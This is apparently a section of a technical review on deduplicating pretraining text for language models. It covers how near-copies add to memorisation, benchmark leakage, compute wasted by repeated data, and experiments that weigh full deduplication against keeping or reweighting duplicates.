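Deduplication would solve the problem if models memorised only exact repeats, but they also memorise from near-copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy contributes. They generated passages of 100 tokens and inserted half of them into public-domain books, each once in its original form and nine times with changes. They continued the training of four existing models, of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, on these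 books. Then they tested how well one could tell from a model's predictions which passages it had trained on. Comparing the result with runs that used exact copies gave the fraction of an exact copy that each altered copy was worth:

| Change to the copy | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| A random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
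| Passage paraphrased by another model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Standard deduplication methods miss many lightly edited copies. If two copies of a 100-token passage differ in only two tokens, one a third of the way through and the other two thirds of the way through, they share no run of 50 tokens, so a suffix array with the usual 50-token threshold doesn't match them. MinHash also misses them if the surrounding pages differ.

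Shilov and colleagues measured how common these copies are in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, which cut the text by half, but more than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times. The researchers picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched a twentieth of the corpus for variants, and scaled up the counts. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 further copies within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as the one used for Wikipedia's articles on French communes.

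A near-copy with up to 14 edits contributed at least 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. If that ratio, measured with ten copies, holds for thousands, the 4,000 near-copies are equivalent to at least 2,400 exact ones. Deleting only the 1,000 verbatim copies would then leave more than two thirds of the exposure in place. Removing 50-token matches also catches many of the closest variants, but an average of 2,500 copies within 20 edits remained. These figures are for heavily repeated text, and most sequences in a corpus have few copies of any kind. *Mosaic Memory* (2024), an earlier version of the work, looked more broadly at duplicated sequences in the Pile, an open corpus of web pages, books, papers and code. Almost 30 per cent of those sequences had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens replaced.

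The experiments used small models and continued training instead of full pretraining, so the exact fractions may not carry over to larger models. They still qualify the tenfold reduction reported in 2021, because Lee and colleagues counted only verbatim output. Lee and colleagues also suspected that stricter deduplication was necessary, because their deduplicated models still copied more when the prompts came from duplicated documents.

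In Shilov and colleagues' tests, paraphrases added little to a model's memory of a particular wording, though they added more when they shared more words with the original. Facts can still be memorised from paraphrases. Wei and colleagues could extract personal details from models trained on many paraphrases of the same biographies. At high copy counts, someone who knew only the person's name could extract more from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than from the one trained on identical copies. Removing copies by their wording therefore offers little protection for a fact that many pages state in different words.

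### Test text in the training data

Lee and colleagues also compared the training and validation parts of their four corpora, which were meant to be separate. The share of validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training data was 4.6 per cent in C4, 4.9 per cent in One Billion Word, 14.4 per cent in RealNews and 0.7 per cent in Wiki-40B. C4's much-repeated sentence about wedding decorations occurs another 61 times in the validation data.

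The overlap improved the scores of models that other groups had already published. Transformer-XL, trained on One Billion Word, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation sentences with a near-duplicate in training and 23.6 on the clean part, the sentences without one. Its score on the full set was 21.8, about 8 per cent better than on the clean part. For GROVER, trained on RealNews, the same gap was 2 per cent in the small version and 3 per cent in the large one. The wider gap in the larger model is better explained by memorisation than by duplicated text being easier to predict, though the latter may account for some of the difference.

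Wei and colleagues removed that doubt for benchmark questions by inserting them at random into training data. In their models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question with its answer raised accuracy on three of the test sets. The models rarely got better at questions from the same set that they had not trained on, and they got worse at those from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. When the researchers inserted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and then tested the models on the same items as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. The models therefore scored higher on leaked questions because they recalled a particular text.

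Leakage is therefore a weaker argument for ordinary deduplication than it may seem, because deduplication keeps one copy of each text, and one copy can be enough to inflate a score. The solution is decontamination, a separate step that compares the training data with the test sets and removes the overlap from one or the other. Lee and colleagues did this by deleting the training copy and keeping the validation copy. Many corpus comparisons skip this step. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, did not decontaminate their corpus, and they cite DataComp-LM and FineWeb as precedents. Developers who do decontaminate usually search for exact runs of words, which misses near-copies. In SlimPajama, thousands of variants per sequence survived even a 20-token rule, and each had at least a fifth of the effect of an exact copy.

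### Wasted steps

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much compute duplicates can waste, assuming that a model learns nothing from copies and that the developer has fresh text to replace them. Repeated passages make up about 7 per cent of the tokens in C4, so a model trained on the published corpus learns from about 7 per cent less text than it could. If the exponent b in the data term B/D^b is 0.3, this raises the term by a factor of 0.93^(-0.3), or about 2 per cent, and the total loss by much less. If three quarters of the text were copies, as with the documents that *Olmo 3* started from, the factor would be 4^0.3, and the term would be about 50 per cent higher. Deduplication should therefore reduce the loss only slightly on a corpus like C4, but a good deal on raw web text.

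The results for C4 agree with this. On its full validation set, Lee and colleagues found similar perplexity for all three versions of the training data. They also found no clear difference on the validation documents without duplicates, so leakage does not explain the lack of improvement on the full set. On documents that did have duplicates in the training data, the models trained on deduplicated data did worse, as expected if the model trained on the original data had memorised those documents. Deduplication did help on other corpora. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points, while repeated runs of a 110-million-parameter model varied by about 1 point. The largest reduction they report is 10 per cent, or about 0.1 in loss. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because they trained only one large model on each training corpus.

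The saving in compute was also modest, and would not be a strong reason to deduplicate on its own. Training for two epochs took 4 per cent fewer steps on the corpus without near-duplicates and gave about the same loss. Lee and colleagues estimated that this saved 230 kilowatt-hours of electricity, more than the 41.5 used to find the near-duplicates.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) provides a better test because it applied the same deduplication to corpora with very different numbers of copies. It trained models of about 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens from each corpus, before and after deduplication, and averaged their accuracy over six tasks. Every run was a single pass, so fresh text replaced whatever was removed. OSCAR, in the table below, is a collection of web text released in several versions.

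| Corpus | Text removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| OSCAR 21.09 | 10.8% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| The Pile | 45.3% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| OSCAR 22.01 | 60.8% | 52.7% | 55.6% |

The gains are larger where there was more to remove. A difference of 0.2 points could easily be noise, but 2.9 points is substantial for models of this size. For comparison, the full set of quality filters lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on OSCAR 22.01 and raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the other three. On the team's own filtered web text, deduplication removed half of what was left and raised accuracy from 54.3 to 56.2 per cent, and from 58.2 to 59.8 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter model. (The developers of FineWeb later got a contrary result when they removed near-duplicates across all snapshots at once.)

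In 2023, Biderman and colleagues trained their Pythia models on the Pile with and without near-duplicates, and the two sets of models scored about the same. The RefinedWeb team offers three explanations. Duplicates in curated text may do less harm than web spam. The Pythia group removed only 30 per cent of the text, while RefinedWeb's stricter procedure removed 45 per cent. And the deduplicated Pile was too small for the planned 300 billion tokens, so the Pythia group had to repeat part of it. This shortage of data alone could account for much of the difference between the two groups' results.

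Deduplicating text may help even when a developer has to repeat it. The RefinedWeb team trained 1-billion-parameter models for 30 billion tokens on 1, 5, 25 or 100 epochs of filtered text, with and without deduplication. Repetition lowered scores less when the text had been deduplicated, and the gap widened with the number of epochs. But the results varied a lot from task to task, and the team calls the experiment too small to be definitive.

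Deduplicating at all matters more than the choice of method. In another set of small runs on an early version of RefinedWeb, the model trained on filtered text with duplicates averaged 43.5 per cent on three tasks. MinHash alone raised this to 46.6 per cent, and cutting repeated passages alone raised it to 47.2. Using both gave 47.1, so adding MinHash to passage removal did not improve accuracy, though MinHash takes little compute and shrinks the corpus before the more demanding suffix-array step. Gowtham and colleagues compared four procedures in 2025, using 1-billion-parameter models, 20 billion tokens and nine benchmarks. Exact matching with MinHash scored 48.2 per cent, and also removing repeated passages raised this to 49.2. Two setups with Bloom filters scored 47.8 and 49.2. All four procedures remove duplicates, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of deduplication itself.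 It does agree with the earlier finding that removing repeated passages as well as whole documents is worthwhile.

One of the RefinedWeb variants suggests that learning from duplicates harms the model as well as wasting steps. When the team kept repeated passages but excluded them from the loss, the model averaged 45.8 per cent. This was 2.3 points above the run with duplicates but below the 47.2 per cent reached by cutting the passages, a gap acknowledged only in the paper's appendix. If the excluded tokens counted towards the 30 billion, as seems likely, the model beat the run with duplicates despite learning from less text. About three fifths of the gain from cutting would then have come from no longer learning the repeated passages, and the rest from the fresh text that replaced them. Much of the repeated text is boilerplate, so poor quality may be part of the explanation. Separating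 quality from repetition requires experiments that repeat ordinary text a controlled number of times.

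## Damage from repeating a small part of the data many times

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90 per cent of the tokens were fresh text, and the other 10 per cent came from a small random sample repeated many times. The sample was no better or worse than the rest of the text, and the test set contained none of it, so any rise in test loss came from the repetition.

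An 800-million-parameter model did worst when it processed 0.1 per cent of the data about 100 times. Its test loss rose almost to that of a model with 340 million parameters, which the paper's abstract rounds to half the size. If the copies had merely been useless, the model would have had a tenth less text to learn from. With an exponent b of 0.3, that raises the data term of the scaling law by only about 3 per cent, which is too little to explain the rise in test loss. The copies must also have interfered with what the model learned from the other 90 per cent of the text.

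### Why a middling number of copies does the most harm

Repetition did little damage when a model was trained on a large sample a few times or a tiny sample thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues explain this with rough arithmetic. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, copies included. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0, a model half its size about 2.2, and any model has a loss of zero on text it has fully memorised. Suppose that memorising the repeated text, which makes up a tenth of the tokens, makes the larger model as bad as the smaller one on everything else. Its average loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. By the same arithmetic, memorising a tenth of the tokens lowers the average as long as the loss on the rest rises by less than a ninth, or about 11 per cent.

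The number of copies affects whether a model can memorise the repeated text and how much of its capacity this uses. A model that sees a large sample only twice has too little capacity and too few passes to memorise it. A tiny sample repeated many times is easy to memorise but uses little capacity. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in between, the model can memorise the sample but uses a large part of its capacity to do so. In their runs, the damage peaked where the loss on the repeated sample approached zero, and they suggest that developers watch for this as a warning sign. When they raised the repeated share of the training data to 90 per cent, the test loss of some models fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

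The repetition particularly harmed copying. To measure this, the researchers put the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel into a model's input 11 times in a row, so the model could predict the later copies by looking back at the earlier ones. With only 3 per cent of training tokens repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. Their ordinary test loss rose no more than if they had been about 15 per cent smaller. Induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look up what followed it, also got weaker. This supports the idea that memorisation crowds out more general skills. But when the researchers looked inside a two-layer model, they could not tell whether its induction head had become less active or other parts were interfering with it.

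### The cost in compute

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is 125 per parameter for a model of 800 million parameters but 10,000 for one of 10 million. In 2026, Chudnovsky and colleagues revisited the question with token budgets that grew with model size. They trained six models of 34 to 344 million parameters, built like the open Qwen3 models, on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. Budgets ranged from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter, except that the largest model was trained only at the standard 20.

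In each run with repetition, about 10 per cent of the D training tokens came from a pool of documents that the model processed R times each, with the copies shuffled among the fresh text. Since the share was fixed, a higher R meant a smaller pool:

pool size = 0.1 × D / R

The researchers varied R from 1 to as high as 20,000 and measured the loss on about 150 million tokens of held-out text. For every combination of model size and budget, the loss was highest at an intermediate R. The peak was 1.0 to 4.2 per cent above the loss without repetition, with a median of 3.1 per cent. Many of the peaks were broad, and in some cases the loss fell only a little from its peak at high R.

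The largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, and about 690 million of those tokens came from the pool. Its loss peaked near R = 155, where the pool held about 4.5 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the run. The compute-equivalent gain at the peak was 0.67, so the repetition wasted a third of the compute.

Without repetition, the fitted curve gives this model a loss of 2.93, of which 0.56 is reducible. A gain of 0.67 corresponds to a reducible loss of 0.56 × 0.67^(-0.317), or 0.64, so the total loss rose by only 2.6 per cent. Because the curve is shallow, offsetting even this small rise takes a lot of compute. A model of about 282 million parameters, trained on 5.6 billion fresh tokens, should do as well as the 344-million-parameter model did with the copies. If the model had simply learned nothing from the copies, about a tenth of the compute would have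 been wasted, so most of the waste came from worse learning on the fresh text.

Chudnovsky and colleagues report the compute wasted at the worst repeat count for each model at 20 tokens per parameter. The last two columns show these figures converted back into loss using their fitted curve.

| Parameters | Compute wasted | Rise in reducible loss | Rise in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 19% | 7% | 3.5% |
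| 48 million | 19% | 7% | 3.1% |
| 63 million | 21% | 8% | 3.2% |
| 93 million | 21% | 8% | 2.7% |
| 153 million | 26% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 344 million | 33% | 14% | 2.6% |

Whether the damage grows with model size depends on how you measure it. As models get larger, the share of compute wasted rises from a fifth to a third, but the percentage increase in total loss tends to fall. The larger models are closer to the loss floor E, so the trend in compute depends on the estimate of E, which comes from six runs. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the 33 per cent figure held up when they left out one run at a time, but they are more confident in the peak itself.

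### A linear regression with the same peak

To test whether this kind of peak comes from some peculiarity of language models, Chudnovsky and colleagues looked for it in linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example has p features, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and a label that is a fixed weighted sum of all of them. The learner uses only the first m features and fits their weights by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error on the training set. The remaining features stand for everything about a document that a model of limited size can't capture.

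The hidden features affect the labels, so the learner mistakes chance correlations between hidden and observed features for real patterns. Across many independent examples these coincidences largely cancel out. Across r copies of one example they are identical, so they add up. If n examples occur once and d examples occur r times each, the expected test error is

H × [1 + tr(M⁻¹(C_u + r²C_d)M⁻¹)], with M = C_u + rC_d

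H is the error the learner makes by ignoring the hidden features, and no amount of data can remove it. C_u and C_d are matrices that summarise the observed features of the unique examples and of the repeated ones (counted once), and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The harm comes from the r² because copying an example r times gives it r times the weight in the fit but multiplies its contribution to the variance by r².

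The formula becomes simpler when the unique examples far outnumber the observed features. If the copies make up a fraction f of the training set, the extra error is roughly

H × f²md / ((1 − f)d + fm)²

With f = 0.1, this is largest when d = m/9, where it adds about 3 per cent to H. The resemblance to the figure for language models means little, since the two losses measure different things. In a larger pool, each example has fewer copies, so its coincidences affect the fit less. In a much smaller pool, the learner fits the few repeated examples almost exactly, but they can distort its weights in only a few of the m possible directions. Hernandez and colleagues gave a similar explanation for language models. Simulations by Chudnovsky and colleagues matched their full formula and also produced a peak at intermediate repeat counts.

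The peak also appears in the regression, so it does not require anything specific to language models, but the regression poorly predicts where the peak lies. In the simplified formula, the worst pool size is proportional to m and does not depend on the length of training. In the language models, the worst repeat count hardly changed with the length of training, so the worst pool size grew as training got longer. It also grew almost in proportion to the square of model size.

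Least squares puts no penalty on large weights, and adding one, a form of regularisation, might reduce the peak. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that a well-chosen penalty removes a related peak in linear regression, which appears as the number of independent examples grows. The proof does not cover copied examples or hidden features. In language models the usual penalty is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. Chudnovsky and colleagues used a small, fixed amount, and Hernandez and colleagues did not study its effect, so neither experiment shows how much of the damage stronger weight decay would prevent.

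The formula also implies that copies do no harm when H is zero, meaning the learner can work out every label from what it observes. This is true of arithmetic, where repetition can even help. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained models of 35 million parameters to multiply two integers and give the remainder after division by 67. Models trained on 600 million different problems did no better than guessing. When a quarter of the training examples came from a random set of 2.5 million problems, repeated 60 times each, accuracy rose to 68 per cent. The regression explains why the copies did no harm here, but not why they helped. Web text is different because nobody can predict the next word with certainty, and a model that memorises a document also learns its chance word choices.

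### Extrapolating to larger models

The worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a power law to these peaks:

worst R = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(-0.96)

If this law held for larger models, the worst count would be about 53 at 1 billion parameters and 8 at 7 billion. That is within the ordinary range for web text, since documents in CuraWeb averaged about four and a half exact copies each before deduplication. At about 60 billion parameters, the worst count would reach 1, which means no repetition at all, so the law must fail somewhere before that size. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using the law for exact predictions about very large models.

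The crossing point is also very uncertain. The researchers fitted a separate law to the size of the worst pool:

worst pool = 7.58 × 10^(-10) × N^1.84 tokens

Under this law, R again reaches 1, where the pool takes up the whole repeated tenth of the training tokens, but at about 160 billion parameters instead of 60 billion. The estimate depends even more on how parameters are counted. Chudnovsky and colleagues include the tables that link each vocabulary token to a list of numbers, which make up most of the parameters in small models. Without these tables, the tested models range from 4.9 million to 169 million parameters, a 34-fold range instead of a tenfold one, and the worst count falls much more slowly with size. A line through the two end points has an exponent of about -0.62 and reaches R = 1 only near 550 billion parameters. Excluding the tables may give a better basis for extrapolation,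 because they are a small share of the total in larger models.

Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated to larger models. They identified the range of repeat counts that caused at least half of the maximum damage, and both ends of this range fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of model size. For a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), their fit puts the range at about 2 to 120 repeats. They expected the true damage at two repeats to be milder, because developers train such models on far more than 100 billion tokens.

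The fitted laws also contradict the preprint's abstract, which states that the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the training set grows in proportion to N and compute in proportion to N². The most damaging amount grows as N^1.84, slightly more slowly than compute. It still outgrows the training set, which is why the law eventually breaks down. A direct fit against compute gives a similar result, with an exponent of 0.93. The abstract that Chudnovsky and colleagues published at ICML omits the claim about compute.

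### Tests with larger models and other kinds of repetition

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested models of up to 1.2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Half of each model's training tokens came from a subset that it processed eight times. On Common Crawl text, this raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters and by 0.022 at 1.2 billion. On program code, the increases were 0.034 and 0.027. Eight repeats did less damage to the larger model, but they should do more if the worst repeat count falls towards eight as models grow. The result counts against that simple extrapolation but doesn't rule it out, because the repeated share was five times as large as in the earlier experiments, and eight repeats is still well below the worst count of about 44 that the power law gives for 1.2 billion parameters.

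Chai and Xiong also confirmed that repetition does more harm when it is concentrated in fewer documents. They compared two training sets with the same number of unique tokens and the same total number of repeats. In one set, half of the tokens came from a subset that the model processed twice. In the other, a third came from a smaller subset that it processed four times, and the loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher. The difference is small, but it held across six pairs of runs, whereas Chudnovsky and colleagues ran each setting only once. Up to 32 repeats, the extra loss was roughly proportional both to the repeated share of the tokens and to the number of repeats. By this rule, at the same repeat count, a corpus in which 2 per cent of the tokens are copies would cause about a fifth as much extra loss as one with 10 per cent.

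Duplicates in a real corpus vary more than those in either experiment. Some documents have two copies and others have thousands, so only some of the duplicated text is near the number of copies that most harms a given model. But all of these experiments repeated exact text, while deduplicated corpora still hold many edited copies and paraphrases. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that semantic duplicates act more like exact copies as models become more capable. The loss of a third of the compute is therefore a worst case for exact copies that make up a tenth of the tokens, measured in a single model of 344 million parameters.

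These results also apply to copies of random documents, judged by the loss on general text. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), repeating a whole corpus evenly does much less harm, and up to about four epochs are almost as good as new data. Developers may also repeat scarce text deliberately to make a model good at that kind of text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Sedova, Seto and colleagues mixed a limited amount of German with plentiful fresh English and measured the loss on German. The best number of repeats rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20.

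Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, ran similar tests with code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, at more than 100 tokens per parameter. As model size increased, the best repeat count rose slightly, while the worst count in Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments fell. Both trends can hold because the experiments measure different things. Repeating the German or medical text more often also trained the model more on the kind of text in the test, and less on general web text. Repeating random web pages has no such benefit, because the copies replace fresh pages of the same kind.

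## The argument for keeping some duplicates

People copy pages that they find useful, and site owners keep such pages online, so the number of copies of a page may carry some information about its quality. A page that appears in fifty crawl snapshots is one its owner has kept online for years, while a page that appears only once may have been an advert for a sale. Full deduplication removes this information by counting every page once. Pages that only ever had one copy then make up a larger share of the corpus, and if they are worse on average, the quality of the training text falls.

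Full deduplication can greatly change the mix of pages in a corpus. Suppose that 10 of every 100 distinct pages appear in 20 snapshots each, and the other 90 appear in only one. The 10 lasting pages supply 200 of the 290 captures, or 69 per cent. Keeping one copy of each page cuts their share to 10 per cent and raises the share of one-off pages from 31 to 90 per cent.

Keeping duplicates can improve the training text if much-copied pages are better than the rest, because those pages take up more of the raw crawl and a developer who samples from it draws them more often. This holds even if a model gains nothing from training on the same page twice. Several experiments that seem to favour keeping duplicates support only this weaker claim.

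### FineWeb's tests

Penedo and colleagues first assumed that more deduplication is always better, and ran MinHash across all 96 of FineWeb's snapshots. They started with the latest, from December 2023, and worked backwards, removing any document that matched one in a snapshot they had already processed. The oldest snapshots were compared with the most others and lost up to 90 per cent of their text. This left 4 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens scored barely higher than one trained on the text with its duplicates left in, and far lower than one trained on RefinedWeb.

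Hugging Face examined a web snapshot from late 2013. Deduplicating it against other snapshots had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. Hugging Face deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The kept text had more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Duplicated lines also made up 1.0 per cent of its characters, compared with 0.58 per cent when the snapshot was deduplicated alone.

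Because the procedure handled later snapshots first, the text it kept from 2013 had no match in any later snapshot. Most of the removed pages were still in the corpus, once each, under a later date. The comparison therefore shows that pages that soon disappeared were worse than pages that lasted, as the argument for keeping duplicates predicts.

Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of these matched RefinedWeb's score. They next tried four lighter methods of removing duplicates across snapshots. One kept a single page per URL, and the others kept a single copy of each line, each longer line, or each run of three lines. These methods removed between 71.5 and 85 per cent of the remaining tokens, and all of them lowered the scores. The URL test is the fairest of the four because removing lines also damages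 the documents that remain.

Hugging Face argues that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents that are present in every snapshot. Removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100 documents, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. Better filters might reduce that harm, it adds, by removing the poor one-off pages directly.

These tests provide little evidence about the effect of repetition itself, because a small sample contains few repeats. In 350 billion tokens drawn from 20 trillion, a page with a copy in all 96 snapshots would appear 1.7 times on average. The per-snapshot corpus must have done better mostly because pages that lasted across many snapshots were more likely to be sampled. A developer who trained on the whole corpus would process some pages dozens of times, which these tests did not examine.

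### How shards treat small and large clusters

Treating each snapshot separately is one way to split a corpus into shards. Other projects assign documents to shards at random and deduplicate each shard alone. Suppose a cluster has k copies, and each copy lands in one of s shards at random. One copy misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/s, so all k copies miss it with probability (1 − 1/s)^k. Every shard that receives at least one copy keeps exactly one, if the program detects all the duplicates. The expected number of copies left is therefore

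s(1 − (1 − 1/s)^k)

| Copies before | Left with 10 shards | Left with 32 shards | Left with 100 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 30.7 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

When each of 32 shards is deduplicated separately, small clusters lose few copies, because two copies have only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same shard. Large clusters shrink to about one copy per shard. Sharding therefore removes most of the mass-produced text and keeps most of the information in small copy counts, even when a developer shards the data only to spread the work over many machines.

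Deduplicating within each snapshot has a different effect from deduplicating within random shards. If a script generates 50,000 near-identical pages within one month, deduplicating by snapshot leaves one of them, while using 100 random shards leaves 100. If a page is captured once in each of 96 snapshots, deduplicating by snapshot keeps all 96 copies, while using random shards keeps about 62. The number of copies left after deduplicating by snapshot therefore reflects how long a page lasted rather than how many copies existed at any one time.

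Zyphra counted clusters of duplicates by size in DCLM-Baseline, the corpus from the DataComp-LM project, and in a larger version of FineWeb-Edu. In both, the number of clusters drops sharply at about 100 members. This is expected if each shard or snapshot is deduplicated separately, because one copy can survive in each, and DCLM-Baseline used 100 shards while FineWeb-Edu draws on 96 snapshots. Zyphra also credits the quality filters. One cluster in DCLM-Baseline still had nearly a million members, all pages rating whether a website is safe or a scam. Sharding can't explain these pages, because at most 100 would have remained if they had been detected as duplicates. DCLM-Baseline's developers used a Bloom filter on word sequences, which defines duplicates differently from the MinHash method Zyphra used to count them.

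### Full removal after a quality filter

If the harm comes from one-off junk, a good quality filter should prevent it. Li and colleagues tested this indirectly while building DCLM-Baseline. They took a tenth of Common Crawl, removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, applied a quality classifier and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens. The model scored 41.7 on the DataComp-LM scale, an average over 22 tasks, when duplicates were removed across the whole sample as a single shard. It scored 40.6 when the sample was split into 32 shards and duplicates were removed only within each one. Full removal did no harm in this test, and its small advantage may be chance, since they treat a one-point gap between smaller models as normal variation.

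Li and colleagues projected that removing duplicates across the whole archive would leave 1.3 trillion tokens, while splitting it into 32 shards and removing duplicates only within each shard would leave 3.9 trillion. Their test used a tenth of the archive, which holds fewer copies of each page than the whole, so it may understate the effect of full removal at scale. When they later ran MinHash over all 3.2 billion documents in the finished corpus, it marked 85 per cent for removal, yet the duplicates did not seem to have hurt the trained models. Li and colleagues conjecture either that only large numbers of copies are harmful, or that removal across a whole corpus eliminates many good documents.

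In *Zyda-2*, Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024) describe a corpus that Zyphra assembled from other open corpora. They found that about 80 per cent of both DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu were internal duplicates, but removing them had only a small effect in early tests. They doubt that text repeated many times is better than other text, because most of the repeated text they looked at was website preambles and similar material. They suggest that deduplication helped earlier corpora by removing spam, and that strict quality filters now remove most of that spam anyway.

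A fully deduplicated corpus can compete with one that keeps some duplicates. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) removed near-duplicates across 99 snapshots and kept 4.4 trillion unique tokens, compared with about 1 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. They added 1.9 trillion tokens of web text that a language model had rephrased or turned into questions and answers. They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, with 73 per cent drawn from either Nemotron-CC or DCLM-Baseline. The models averaged 57.8 per cent on ten benchmarks with Nemotron-CC and 57.0 with DCLM-Baseline. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25, Nemotron-CC scored 53.0 and DCLM-Baseline 53.4. But the two corpora also differ in their filters and synthetic text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deduplication.

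### Copy count as a guide to selection

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of copy count more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of four different 138-billion-token samples from DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens. The first column of scores uses the same 22-task scale as before.

| Sample | 22 tasks | MMLU |
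|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy per cluster, then random documents | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| One copy per cluster, from clusters of seven or more | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Whole clusters, with the corpus's own pattern of repeats | 34.1 | 25.1 |

The random sample takes less than 4 per cent of the corpus, so it contains few repeats, but it is more likely to include a document that has many copies. That alone made it better than the sample that gave every distinct document the same chance. The sample from clusters of seven or more did about as well, although its rule excludes over 96 per cent of documents. These results support the claim that copied pages are better, at least among pages a classifier has already approved.

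The sample of whole clusters did far worse than the others. Su and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of DCLM-Baseline's tokens are unique. If the sample had the same proportion, the model learned from about 36 billion distinct tokens, many of them repeated very often. Copy count therefore helped in choosing documents, but training on the copies hurt the model. This fits the earlier experiments on repetition. It also means that a small random sample can make a heavily duplicated corpus look better than it would in a run long enough to use most of it.

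The benefit of keeping duplicates also depends on the deduplication method used for comparison. Fang and colleagues' own MinHash settings produced the 41.7 above. A version of DCLM-Baseline that Zyphra had deduplicated with a stricter definition of a match scored 43.6, only 0.8 points below the random sample. For 12-billion-parameter models the gap was 1.7 points (53.3 against 55.0). When Fang and colleagues trained on smaller samples for ten epochs instead of one, the deduplicated text scored higher on the 22 tasks, at 49.5 against 49.0, but the corpus with duplicates stayed ahead on MMLU. They expect deduplication to matter more in larger runs with more repetition, though a half-point gap is weak evidence for that.

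Fang and colleagues got their best results by combining copy count with a quality score. They ranked the documents by each measure, gave every document the worse of its two ranks, and took one copy of each from the top of the list. This raised the score to 46.1 on the 22 tasks and 46.0 on MMLU. They report 41.7 and 28.5 for selection by copy count alone, but they report the same figures for full deduplication, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

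Another experiment had less text to choose from, starting with a 280-billion-token sample that kept the corpus's own pattern of repeats. Reaching 138 billion tokens from this sample without using poor documents requires some repetition. Repeating each document up to five times, depending on its quality score, gave 41.2 on the 22 tasks, compared with 34.1 when each document kept the number of copies found on the web.

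### Rehydration

Rehydration applies the same idea deliberately, by including each deduplicated document a number of times based on its original copy count. The open research group LLM360 recommends this for TxT360, a corpus of about 5 trillion tokens from 99 snapshots and a set of curated sources. It calls the raw distribution after deduplication suboptimal, and its recipe expands the corpus to more than 15 trillion tokens. A document that had 2 to 5 copies appears 3 times, one with up to 100 copies appears 5 times, one with up to 1,000 appears 8 times, and anything above that appears 10 times. The number of appearances grows much more slowly than the number of copies, though a document that had two copies appears more often than it did originally.

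The evidence for these particular weights is thin. In *Update results.py*, written for the project's web page, victormiller reports that the team compared 1.5 trillion tokens of TxT360, sampled using the weights, with 1.5 trillion tokens of FineWeb on ten evaluations. TxT360 did better, but the two corpora differ in more than their weights. In *Upsampling experiment details*, a team member told egor-pakhomov that they believed the team had expanded the whole corpus first and then sampled from it. In that case, the sample held about a tenth of the expanded text, and even a document with a weight of 10 would occur about once. Like FineWeb's tests, this one would mostly have measured the choice of documents rather than the effect of repeating them.

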